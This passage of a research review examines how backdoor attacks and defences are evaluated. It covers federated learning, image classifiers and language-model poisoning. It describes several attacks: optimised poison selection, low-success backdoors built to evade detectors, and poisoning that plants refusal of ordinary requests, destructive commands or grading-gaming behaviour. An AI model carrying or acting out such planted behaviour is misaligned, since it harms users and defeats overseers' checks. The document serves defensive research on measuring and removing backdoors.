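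Dao and colleagues also found an error in the official A3FL code. It lets triggered images take values between −2 and 2 when the valid range is 0 to 1, and correcting it made the attack much less efficient. If Lachnit and Karame carried the error over into their own software, their A3FL figures are too high under both sets of settings. The error is unlikely to explain all of the attack's strength, since A3FL still averaged 96.9% on CIFAR-10 at the end of the attack in the benchmark's own tests with plain averaging. FoolsGold did not help in those tests while the attack lasted, with BDA at 100%, although the lifespan fell from 299 rounds to 126. This result is consistent with the 95.0% that Lachnit and Karame measured under the original settings, and suggests that FoolsGold's benefit against A3FL depends on how the honest clients train.

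The benchmark also tests the server's learning rate, which scales the averaged update before the server adds it to the model. With a fixed pixel trigger, a higher server rate made the backdoor stronger during the attack and quicker to fade afterwards. In the two-group model, this differs from the effect of the clients' rate because the server's rate multiplies honest and malicious updates alike, so it speeds up whichever group is active without changing the balance between them. Dao and colleagues recommend a middle value, between 0.4 and 0.6.

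No direct replication of the recommended settings seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the closest work, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-tested six backdoor attacks, including A3FL, on images, text and tables. They limited the attacker to 1–10% of clients, chose participants at random, and let clients differ in data, speed and connection quality. Attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable and varied more between datasets, and several stopped working or visibly damaged the main task. They also found that scaling up malicious updates can significantly reduce main-task accuracy, which fits FCBA's collapse.

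Their results support the complaint that convenient test conditions exaggerate attacks. They did not test whether well-chosen settings limit attacks, because they gave honest clients a standard setting of 5 epochs and a batch size of 64, and compared idealised with realistic conditions. Their survey of 14 federated learning platforms shows why a remedy based on settings would be useful, since only three of the platforms offer an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning, while any operator can change a learning rate or the number of epochs.

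The adaptive attackers in these experiments changed only their hyperparameters. An attacker who had read the paper could also design a new trigger or loss to counter the recommended settings. Lachnit and Karame claim that well-chosen settings for honest clients can weaken any attack, but testing four attacks with a partial search over their settings cannot establish this.

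## Do reported accuracy and success figures show whether a defence works?

Outside federated learning, too, researchers often test a defence on a few attacks at a few settings. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 backdoor defences in November 2025 and re-ran 15 of them with the original code. Their more than 3,000 experiments combined five attacks, four network designs, three image datasets and four poisoning rates, and included runs with no attack. The successful runs took over 170 days of computing.

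About 73% of the defences in the review relied on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, but if Krauß and colleagues are right to object to fixed loss weights, that attacker was often weak. There was no standard poisoning rate. The most common rates were 1% and 5%, while about a tenth of the papers used 20% and a twentieth used 0.5%.

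Many papers also leave out the BDA of the undefended model. Abad and colleagues measured it and found that on MNIST, a clean-label attack called Narcissus never exceeded a BDA of 0.2% without a defence. Reporting a BDA of 0.1% with a defence would therefore not show that the defence worked, because the attack had already failed.

A published baseline can be misleading. For ResNet-18, a common image network, the review lists ImageNet accuracy of 57.7% for the clean model and 63.8% to 65.2% for the attacked ones. Every attacked model scores at least 6 points higher than the clean one, probably because something went wrong in training the clean model. Any accuracy drop calculated from that baseline would be meaningless.

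### One defence, several verdicts

The next table shows part of the review's results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. PDB plants a protective backdoor during training, Metasift looks for a clean subset of the training data, and Spectral Signatures discards examples with unusual internal features. The figures are averages over networks and attacks.

| Defence | MTA, no attack | BDA at 0.5% poison | BDA at 1% | BDA at 5% | BDA at 20% |
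|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 71.6% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |

Metasift has the lowest BDA of the five defences at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and the second highest at 20%, so its rank depends on the rate a researcher chooses. Undefended clean models averaged 79.9% accuracy over the four networks. PDB falls 8.3 points below that average and the other four defences fall further, so a defender who accepts a loss of at most 5 points (ε_def) could use none of them.

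The columns for different poisoning rates probably do not cover the same attacks. A clean-label attacker can poison only images from the target class, and each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100. Narcissus, a clean-label attack and one of the hardest to remove, therefore cannot appear in the last two columns. Its absence could explain why PDB and NAD seem to do better at 5% poison than at 1%.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default hyperparameters. Metasift had the best result of any defence on ImageNet, keeping accuracy at about 71% and BDA at or below 1.4%, but it ruined the CIFAR-100 models. NAD did the opposite, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues call default values the only fair choice but concede that these values probably make several defences look worse than they are.

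The collapsed ImageNet models also show that BDA means little on its own. NAD's average BDA on ImageNet was 50% at most poisoning rates, and also 50% when nobody had attacked the model. Other averages for collapsed models were 42.9% and 57.1%, or three sevenths and four sevenths. Each of these models probably gave every image the same label, which was the attacker's in about half of the runs.

A single run can also make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is. In ten repetitions of one test on CIFAR-100, accuracy was stable for most defences, but BDA fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

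### A curve in place of a point

Even when measured correctly, BDA and accuracy drop describe only one setting of an attack. In *TROJANZOO* (2020), which introduced a software platform for testing attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues called these two figures insufficient because they do not show how well an attack can trade one for the other. They varied the share of triggered images in the training data, kept the accuracy drop within 3 points, and plotted BDA against the drop for seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

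All seven curves rose steeply at first, so an attacker could raise BDA a lot while losing little accuracy, as in the earlier example with attacks P, Q, R and S.

Pang and colleagues rescaled each curve so that both axes ran from 0 to 1, which makes the shapes easy to compare but hides how much each curve changes. A curve that rises from 10% to 12% looks as high as one that rises from 10% to 100%. The rescaling can hide large differences, since the BDA of the seven attacks ranged from 11.5% to 100% with a trigger of the same size and transparency. Curves plotted in plain percentages would show both the shape and the size of the change.

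The defence results also need to be read alongside main-task accuracy. Two of the most robust methods were adversarial retraining, which trains the model on deliberately disturbed images, and manifold projection, which reconstructs each image before classifying it. Both lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 to 12 points. They would rank near the top of a table sorted by BDA, but few operators could accept that loss of accuracy.

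### A close look at one adaptive test

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for developers who train on data they cannot check. The developer attaches a small side branch to the network and trains the two together. A trigger is usually a simpler pattern than an animal or a vehicle, so the side branch learns it within the first few epochs. Extra loss terms then push the side branch and the main network to learn different things, and the developer removes the side branch after training. Across ten attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, average backdoor accuracy (BDA) fell from 94.5% to 0.4%, while main-task accuracy (MTA) fell from 94.5% to 93.4%.

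They also tested three attackers who know the defence, the network's design and the clean data, but cannot interfere with training. The first makes poisoned images harder to learn so that the side branch does not learn them early. The second tries to stop the side branch from learning them at all. The third makes the network's internal features for poisoned images resemble those for clean images.

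| Adaptive attack | Network | MTA and BDA before defence | MTA and BDA after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the learning of poisoned images | ResNet-18 | 88.23%, 99.99% | 94.49%, 0% |
| Keep them out of the side branch | ResNet-18 | 81.04%, 99.84% | 94.16%, 0.01% |
| Make their features look clean | WRN-16-1 | 75.58%, 80.84% | 90.03%, 1.90% |

Suppose the attacker's own bound, ε_adv, is 5 points. Checking whether the first attack stays within it requires the accuracy of a clean ResNet-18, which Zhu and colleagues do not report. The clean accuracy they do report, 91.19%, is only 3 points above the attack's 88.23%, but it belongs to WRN-16-1, a smaller network. Their undefended ResNet-18 models scored between 93.49% and 95.09% under the ten ordinary attacks, and the clean ResNet-18 of Pang and colleagues scored 95.37%. Against these figures, the first attack lowers accuracy by roughly 5.3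 to 7.1 points, which exceeds the bound.

The other two miss it by much more. The second loses at least 12 points, and the third loses 15.6 points against the correct clean model. None of the three would be feasible for an attacker who can accept a loss of at most 5 points.

The bound only takes options away from the attacker, so a defence that withstands the best unbounded attack must also withstand the best bounded one. But nothing suggests that these three are the best unbounded attacks. Each comes from one hand-designed loss, and an attacker who took more care to preserve accuracy might also have produced a trigger that survives the defence.

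Another problem is that the "before" accuracy of 88.23% apparently describes the substitute model that the attacker uses to design the trigger. That model is trained for 10 epochs, while the standard procedure for the defended network is 200 epochs from a random start. The longer training could explain why accuracy rose by 6 points, which would otherwise be an odd effect for a defence.

Ordinary retraining, without any side branch, might also explain part of the fall in BDA. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the optimised triggers transfer poorly to a newly trained network. Training an undefended ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the same poisoned images would settle this. High BDA and an accuracy near 94% would mean that the defence had beaten a feasible adaptive attack, whereas low BDA would mean that the attack had failed on its own. Until someone runs that experiment or designs a better attack,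 the defence remains untested against a feasible adaptive attacker.

The paper's results for WaNet suggest a weakness that such an attacker might exploit. WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, lowers the accuracy of WRN-16-1 by only 1.5 points. A side branch of two blocks held WaNet's BDA to 1.3%, but BDA was 81.7% with one block and 80.4% with three. Zhu and colleagues derive the number of blocks from the network's design, so a defender can apply the rule without knowing the trigger. They also suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, but this does not help a defender who cannot measure BDA.

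### Losses that the average conceals

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a larger drop in one class. In a class-by-class comparison on CIFAR-10, the defended model's average accuracy was about 1.1 points below the clean model's, while accuracy on class 0, the attacker's target in these experiments, fell from 90.8% to 84.4%. Zhu and colleagues describe the decreases as minor, but a defender who allows a drop of at most 5 points in any class would have to reject the model.

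Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, show that such a loss can disappear from the average entirely. They measure the loss in class c as

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\ A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

where A_c is accuracy on that class before or after the repair. Setting gains to zero stops an improvement in one class from cancelling a loss in another. If one class loses 20 points and a second gains 20, average accuracy does not move, but the largest D_c is 20.

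In one test on CIFAR-100, a repair method called D3 cut BDA to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions. Some of that loss is probably noise, since each class has only 100 test images and the largest of 100 noisy losses will be large even by chance. If the models before and after repair disagreed on a fifth of the images in every class, chance alone would produce a worst loss of around 11 points. The measured loss is more than twice that, so much of it is likely to be real.

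### Does the attacker want the highest BDA?

Most of the formulas so far assume that the attacker wants BDA to be as high as possible. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, dispute this. Someone who supplies a finished model can decide how often its trigger works. A trigger that nearly always works gives a detector a strong signal, so an attacker who expects an inspection may prefer one that works less often.

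They compared clean models, ordinary backdoored models and deliberately weakened ones. The table gives the scores from one of their detectors, *DeBackdoor*, which uses the smooth version of BDA described earlier.

| Images | Clean | Ordinary backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

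The detector caught the ordinary backdoors but classified the weakened ones as clean. Three other detectors failed in the same way. FreeEagle, which looks for one class that dominates the model's internal activity, raises an alarm when a score is above 1. It scored an ordinary CIFAR-10 backdoor at 2.51 and a weakened one at 0.22. Accuracy on ordinary images was largely unchanged.

The gap between 0.91 and 0.16 overstates how well the weakened models evade detection. In the class-by-class results for one CIFAR-10 trigger, the attacker's class scored 0.15 in the weakened model, but another class scored 0.40. A detector that does not know the target would use the highest score, which is still far below the ordinary backdoor's 0.92 and would point to the wrong class. On the digits, a threshold between 0.32 and 0.48 would have separated the weakened model from the clean one. However, Riaz and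 Yu do not report how much clean models vary, so the threshold's false alarm rate is unknown.

The obvious reply is that a backdoor that rarely works is worth less. How much less depends on the chance of detection. If an attacker gains nothing from a model that the defender rejects, the expected success is

$$V = (1 - d)\times \mathrm{BDA}$$

where d is the probability of detection. With invented figures, a backdoor with a BDA of 95% and a 90% chance of detection gives V = 9.5%. One with a BDA of 20% and a 10% chance of detection gives 18%, so the weaker backdoor is the better choice. If the defender's detector caught the strong one only half the time, V would be 47.5% and the attacker should go back to maximising BDA.

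The reply is strongest when the attacker cannot choose the input. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign needs it to work on whichever car comes past. Riaz and Yu instead consider an attacker who keeps a copy of the model, tries many triggered inputs in private and submits only one that works. If each try succeeds independently with probability 5%, 59 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. But a clean model also makes mistakes. If it makes the error the attacker wants 1% of the time, the same search without a backdoor takes 299 tries, which is still very little computation. A weakened backdoor may therefore give this attacker little advantage over relying on ordinary errors.

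In the first of two measurements of what the weakened backdoor adds, Riaz and Yu altered images step by step until the model gave the target label. Ordinary images on a clean model needed about 30 steps, while triggered images on a weakened model needed about two. Both the image and the model changed, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor. Triggered images on a clean model would have been the right control. The reduction also matters little to an attacker who can easily run 30 steps.

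The paper's second measurement is more relevant. Blurring the images and reducing their colour depth undid 80% of the step-by-step alterations but only 0.05% of the weakened backdoor's successes. If this result is reliable, the backdoor gives the attacker inputs that survive routine processing, which ordinary adversarial examples often do not. The paper does not give the number of images tested, and a rate of 0.05% would require at least 2,000.

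The largest omission is that Riaz and Yu plot the BDA of the weakened models but never give the numbers. Without them, a reader cannot calculate V or tell how far the remaining success is above the baseline. The results still show that four detectors can miss a backdoor whose trigger works less often, but they are weaker evidence that such a backdoor is useful to an attacker.

A low BDA after a defence therefore does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Song and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which suppressed backdoors returned quickly or could be reactivated. If BDA falls to 2%, the tested trigger now rarely works, but the model may still associate it with the attacker's intended output.

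### What a sound report states

The first thing to check is the reference model, because every accuracy drop is measured against it. None of the six evaluation protocols that Xu and colleagues audited includes a matched model that was never poisoned. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* does include one, and measures accuracy and BDA on both it and the backdoored model, using the same triggered inputs. This gives both the accuracy drop and the baseline BDA. When the evaluator does not know which examples are poisoned, a separately trained clean model can replace the matched one. Xu and colleagues found that this substitution introduced an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for defences whose results vary little between random seeds.

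Researchers should also state both bounds before seeing the results, and say whether each applies to individual classes as well as to the average.

Papers should report the poisoning rate and the amount of clean data the defender has alongside every BDA. Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of unpoisoned models by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. If a defence may lower accuracy by at most 2 points, the amount of clean data alone determines whether fine-pruning is feasible.

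Measuring backdoor success at several poisoning rates is better than measuring it at one, because it can rise very suddenly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an example in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model. Success was just distinguishable from noise with 15 poisoned examples, about 50% with 19, and over 90% with 23, while accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. Tests at 15 and 23 examples would therefore support opposite conclusions about the same attack.

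Finally, a report should describe what the attacker knows, what it can change and how hard the researchers searched for its best attack. Abad and colleagues also ask for repeated runs and for equal tuning of every defence in a comparison. With invented figures, the core of such a report could fit in a small table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Matched clean model: MTA 92.0%, baseline BDA 1.0% |
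| Attacker's bound | 2 points below the clean model under the same training |
| Defender's bound | 2 points below the undefended model, attacked or not; 5 points in any class |
| Defender's data | 2,500 clean images |
| Highest BDA without defence | 62% at 0.1% poison, 94% at 1%, 99% at 5% |
| Highest BDA with defence | 3% at 0.1% poison, 14% at 1%, 31% at 5% |
| Cost of the defence | 0.9 points with no attack, at most 1.6 under attack |
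| Attacker | Knows the defence and its settings, controls only the data, best of 200 trials |
| Repetitions | Ten, with the spread shown for each figure |

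## How do the two objectives carry over to language models?

Counting backdoor successes is simple for a classifier because its output either matches the attacker's label or doesn't. A language model writes text, and one prompt can have many good and many harmful answers. Evaluators therefore need a rule for what counts as a backdoor success, and several tests of whether the model still does everything else its users want.

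### Judging text

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the response for the attacker's target text, as Muhamed and colleagues do. This check is easy to run and repeatable, but it can mislead. In their task where the attacker wants help with harmful requests, a response counts as a success if it contains a set phrase of agreement, even if nothing harmful follows.

Other researchers use a second language model as a judge. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used GPT-4o to decide whether a model had complied with a harmful request. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also uses a judge model, because human grading is subjective and costly. Judges make mistakes, however, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that one of theirs was lenient.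 A lenient judge also marks some of a clean model's responses as successes, so BDA needs a baseline for language models as much as it does for images.

The trigger's position can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested one attack on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 33 of 50 prompts with the trigger at the start and on 9 of 50 with the trigger at the end. Position therefore seems to matter for this attack, although they conclude that it has little effect.

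Main-task accuracy becomes a set of scores on benchmarks for mathematics, code, general knowledge and other skills. For open-ended answers, researchers use a judge's rating or measure how similar the answers are to those of a reference model.

A third quantity is the false-trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that still produce the attacker's behaviour. In a classifier, a false trigger usually produces a wrong answer, which lowers MTA. But if a language model switched to German in one out of twenty conversations without the trigger, a multiple-choice benchmark would probably not detect it.

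Souly and colleagues measure this in two ways. Their "clean accuracy", which is not the same as MTA, is the share of responses to untriggered prompts that don't show the attacker's behaviour. Their "near-trigger accuracy" is the same share for prompts with a phrase that resembles the trigger. The second measure matters because inputs other than the exact trigger can activate a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that altered versions of their triggers also produced harmful responses.

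### One bound becomes several

*MirageBackdoor* (2026) writes the attacker's problem for language models much as Lachnit and Karame do for classifiers, and adds a cap on the poisoning rate. With m benchmarks and a false-trigger rate, the problem becomes

$$\max_{P}\ \mathrm{BDA}(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_j^{\text{clean}} - U_j(P) \le \varepsilon_j \ \ (j = 1,\dots,m), \quad F(P) \le \varphi, \quad |P| \le k$$

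P is the set of poisoned examples, and k is the largest number the attacker can insert. Uⱼ is the score on benchmark j, and εⱼ is the largest acceptable drop in that score. F is the false-trigger rate, and φ is its limit. The defender minimises BDA subject to its own bounds, which may also cover response time and safety.

A single bound on the average score can hide a large loss in one skill, just as it can in one class of images. These invented scores show how:

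| Skill | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66 | 67 | +1 |
| Reasoning | 58 | 59 | +1 |
| Reading | 81 | 82 | +1 |
| Mathematics | 54 | 55 | +1 |
| Code | 49 | 41 | −8 |
| Average | 61.6 | 60.8 | −0.8 |

A language model can satisfy a 1-point bound on the drop in its average benchmark score even if its coding gets worse by enough for programmers to notice. If the other scores stay the same, a bound of ε on the drop in the average of m scores lets one score fall by up to m × ε. A 1-point bound therefore allows a drop of 5 points with five benchmarks and 20 points with twenty.

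*Suppression Is Not Erasure* reports that a small language model scored 38.3% on 300 multiple-choice questions after the paper's defence, compared with 38.7% for the base model. But on one set of add-on weights, the defence reduced the share of answers in the required format from 100% to 86%, while fine-pruning kept it at 94%.

Separate bounds have a drawback too. If a harmless change has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. An evaluator with many benchmarks therefore needs looser individual bounds or a second test for every apparent failure.

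### A near-constant number of documents

Limits on the amount of poisoned data also need rethinking, because many papers state them as a percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, except for some of the smaller models, which were trained on half or twice as many. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger.

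The study measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. It compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an average perplexity increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

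The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a percentage limit can be converted into a number of documents:

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

A limit of 0.001% would stop this attack on the small model, but on the large one it would allow six times as many documents as the attacker needs. A limit on the number of documents describes the attacker's effort better. The resistance point in Mithridates has the same problem because it is also a percentage. A model trained on more data could have a lower resistance point even if the attacker still needs the same number of documents.

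The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays constant across dataset sizes only if the way of training stays the same. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a BDA above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its value raised the number needed from 20 to 90. A higher learning rate therefore helped the attacker, but it helped the defender in Lachnit and Karame's federated experiments. Honest clients had their own learning rate in those experiments, while clean and poisoned examples share one in fine-tuning.

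Poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, changed ordinary behaviour little. The models trained from scratch still wrote coherent text without the trigger. Souly and colleagues also trained another model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, to switch to German, and eight of its scores on standard benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 points. However, they ran the benchmarks after 995 further steps of clean training. Such training weakened the backdoor in their other tests, so the scores may not describe the model when BDA was highest.

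The fine-tuning results depend heavily on the reference model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, with or without 100 poisoned ones, and asked 100 questions per test:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, no poison | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
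| Everyday physics, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless questions refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model is more accurate on all three tests than the model fine-tuned without poison, so the attack satisfies any ε_adv. It is 7 to 30 points less accurate than the original model. Souly and colleagues attribute part of this loss to format, since the fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions and the models struggled to answer with a letter. The poisoned model's refusal rate on harmless questions was also 10 points higher than its unpoisoned counterpart's, which the accuracy scores don't capture. That gap could be due to chance, since the comparison used only 100 questions and one model of each kind.

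These experiments tested simple behaviours in models of modest size, and later training greatly weakened the backdoors. About 100 corrective examples cut BDA to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. Souly and colleagues do not claim to have shown an attack that lasts through the full development of a commercial model.

### Choosing which examples to poison

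A count alone does not determine success either, because it also matters which examples the attacker poisons. Muhamed and colleagues treat that choice as an optimisation problem with a limited number of trials. Each trial fine-tunes a model on the clean data plus one candidate set and measures the backdoor. Their method, SAILS, works as follows:

1. Run trials on 500 random sets, and train a small text model to predict a set's result from its wording.
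2. Use this predictor to score 500,000 new sets.
3. Run trials on ten of them, eight with the best scores and two chosen at random.
4. Retrain the predictor on all the results so far, and repeat until the trials run out.

The predictor learns from the loss on triggered prompts rather than from BDA because, in one task, 82% of random sets had a BDA of zero, so BDA could not distinguish between them.

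A wrong prediction does limited harm, because the trials make the final choice. Let R be a set's true success and R̂ its predicted success. Let S_best be the best of the scored sets, S_out the best of those tried, and A the group with the highest scores, all of which go to trial. Then

$$R(S_{\text{best}}) - R(S_{\text{out}}) \le \big[R(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat R(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ + \min_{S \in A}\big[\hat R(S) - R(S)\big]_+$$

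where [x]₊ means x if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that the best set would reach 80% but the predictor gives it 70%, and that the most accurate prediction among the sets tried is 4 points too high. The attacker then loses at most 10 + 4 = 14 points by not trying every set.

The main tests covered three behaviours in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: refusing ordinary requests, giving a destructive computer command and agreeing to harmful requests. In the small version of each test, the attacker added two to five examples to 100 or 200 clean ones.

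| Selection method | Trials | Average BDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average set | 1,500 | 24% |
| Random, best set | 1,500 | 56% |
| Adding up each example's estimated effect | 1,500 | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 77% |
| SAILS | 3,000 | 81% |

Muhamed and colleagues report that SAILS gains 30 points over methods that score examples one by one, but they gave those methods ten trials and SAILS 1,500. With equal trials, the gain is 21 points. Scoring examples separately fails because the examples interact. In the refusal task, a well-chosen set of four reached 76%, while four copies of the best single example reached 0%.

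One small benchmark takes about 76 GPU-hours, at roughly three minutes a trial. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that such a search costs $75 to $150 in cloud computing. Full-size trials take 40 minutes each, so 1,500 of them would take 1,000 GPU-hours. The attacker can avoid most of that computation by training the predictor on small trials and running only about ten full-size ones. This approach gave an average BDA of 69%, compared with 28% for random sets.

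An attacker also needs a model and data similar to the victim's. Sets chosen for Llama 3 beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models in two of the tasks, but on only four of nine in the third.

In these benchmarks, a defence tested on randomly chosen poison would face an attack with an average BDA of 24%, although the same number of better-chosen examples can reach 77%. Evaluators can more than double BDA without SAILS by drawing several random sets and keeping the strongest. Muhamed and colleagues did not test their selected sets against any defence, so nobody yet knows whether these backdoors are also harder to remove. The false-trigger rate stayed below 5%.

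### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data does not reliably weaken the poison in a dataset. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, BDA fell to 0% if each training step used the whole dataset, but it still reached 71% in some runs with ordinary small batches.

Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean data creates the backdoor. They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it respond to prompts containing a trigger with 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, on those lists, and it never answered in German. After they mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists without the trigger, the model answered 72% of triggered prompts in German, and it never used German for prompts without the trigger. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had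 no such effect.

Poisoning a smaller share of the dataset can make the attack stronger. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, BDA peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and was 0% when all or none were.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It links German mainly to the task, and the link doesn't show in conversation. Clean lists without the trigger rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the trigger. In a simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that appears on triggered prompts is

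$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data, 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples, and still 3% if the clean examples are unrelated. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the fact that 76% is close to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula.

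The experiments support the role of q. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under an unusual instruction. Training on these examples alone produced harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction. The rate was 15.7% when matching clean examples made up most of the data, and 9.7% when general instructions replaced them.

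Most of the evidence for this effect comes from two small language models, and one of them learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists. The number lists also never show the attacker's behaviour directly, whereas the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments did, and this difference may matter. Still, a defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could find no backdoor, then create one by mixing the batch with clean data.

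### Defences with a bound on lost utility

Several defences from 2026 treat utility as a constraint, though few set a numerical limit in advance. In *Defusing the Trigger*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) aim for a low BDA with bounded losses of utility and speed. Their defence, TIARA, works while the model is in use. When a backdoor activates, the model tends to concentrate its attention on a few words of the prompt, and TIARA spreads that attention out. They chose its settings using only clean prompts and then kept them fixed, so they did not need to know the trigger.

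They compared ten defences on three models, four attacks and three datasets, and recorded each defence's largest loss on any one dataset. Without a defence, BDA averaged 96.9%. The bound on that largest loss determines which defence is best:

| Bound on the largest loss | Best feasible defence | BDA | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Worked examples in the prompt | 18.7% | 65.2% |
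| 4 points | TIARA | 11.5% | 12.9% |
| 6.5 points | BEEAR, which retrains the model | 10.6% | None |
| 7 points | W2SDefense, which also retrains it | 10.0% | None |

If the operator also limits the added time to 20%, none of the ten is feasible at 3 points. At 4 points, TIARA is feasible only when measured against a comparable implementation, where it adds 12.9% to the time. Against a faster standard implementation, it adds 23.3%. TIARA also almost triples the wait for the first word.

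The three datasets cover school mathematics and conversation but not code. Li and colleagues did test code, using HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Their defence removes about 0.1% of the model's neurons. They report a relative fall in BDA of more than 95%, while the model kept 97% of its normal performance on average over HumanEval and two other benchmarks. That average could hide a loss like the one in the invented scores.

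Defences that change the model itself may put utility at more risk. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing a backdoor this way could lower scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The paper suggests that the training that planted the backdoor had also improved the model, so removing the backdoor could reduce that improvement.

Other papers report little or no loss. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* found no substantial drop in scores on a conversation benchmark, and some scores rose. *Critical-CoT* (2026), which defends models that reason step by step, lowered BDA from over 80% to below 1%. On one mathematics benchmark, a defended Qwen3 model scored slightly higher than the undefended backdoored one. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does set a numerical limit on the loss, but for a rival method, which prunes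 as much as possible while keeping utility within 2.5% of the baseline.

Safety may need a constraint of its own. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that removing a backdoor could make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor and the habit of refusing share some of the model's internal activity. They represent each as one or more directions, meaning patterns of activity written as vectors. If b is the backdoor direction, R holds the refusal directions and W is a matrix of weights, the edited matrix W* must satisfy

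$$b^{\top} W^{*} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R^{\top} W^{*} = R^{\top} W$$

The first condition requires removing the backdoor's part of the output, and the second requires preserving the part that controls refusal. Suppose that a layer outputs (2, 1), the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). The backdoor part is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the output leaves (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the refusal part from 2 to 0.8. Kim and colleagues' edit changes only the second number and gives (2, −1.5). This reduces the backdoor part to 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 and keeps the refusal part at 2. If the two directions were identical, no edit could meet both conditions.

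Their method had the lowest average BDA of the defences they tested, with 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code. It also changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts the least. But it requires the trigger, which a defender first has to find by other means.
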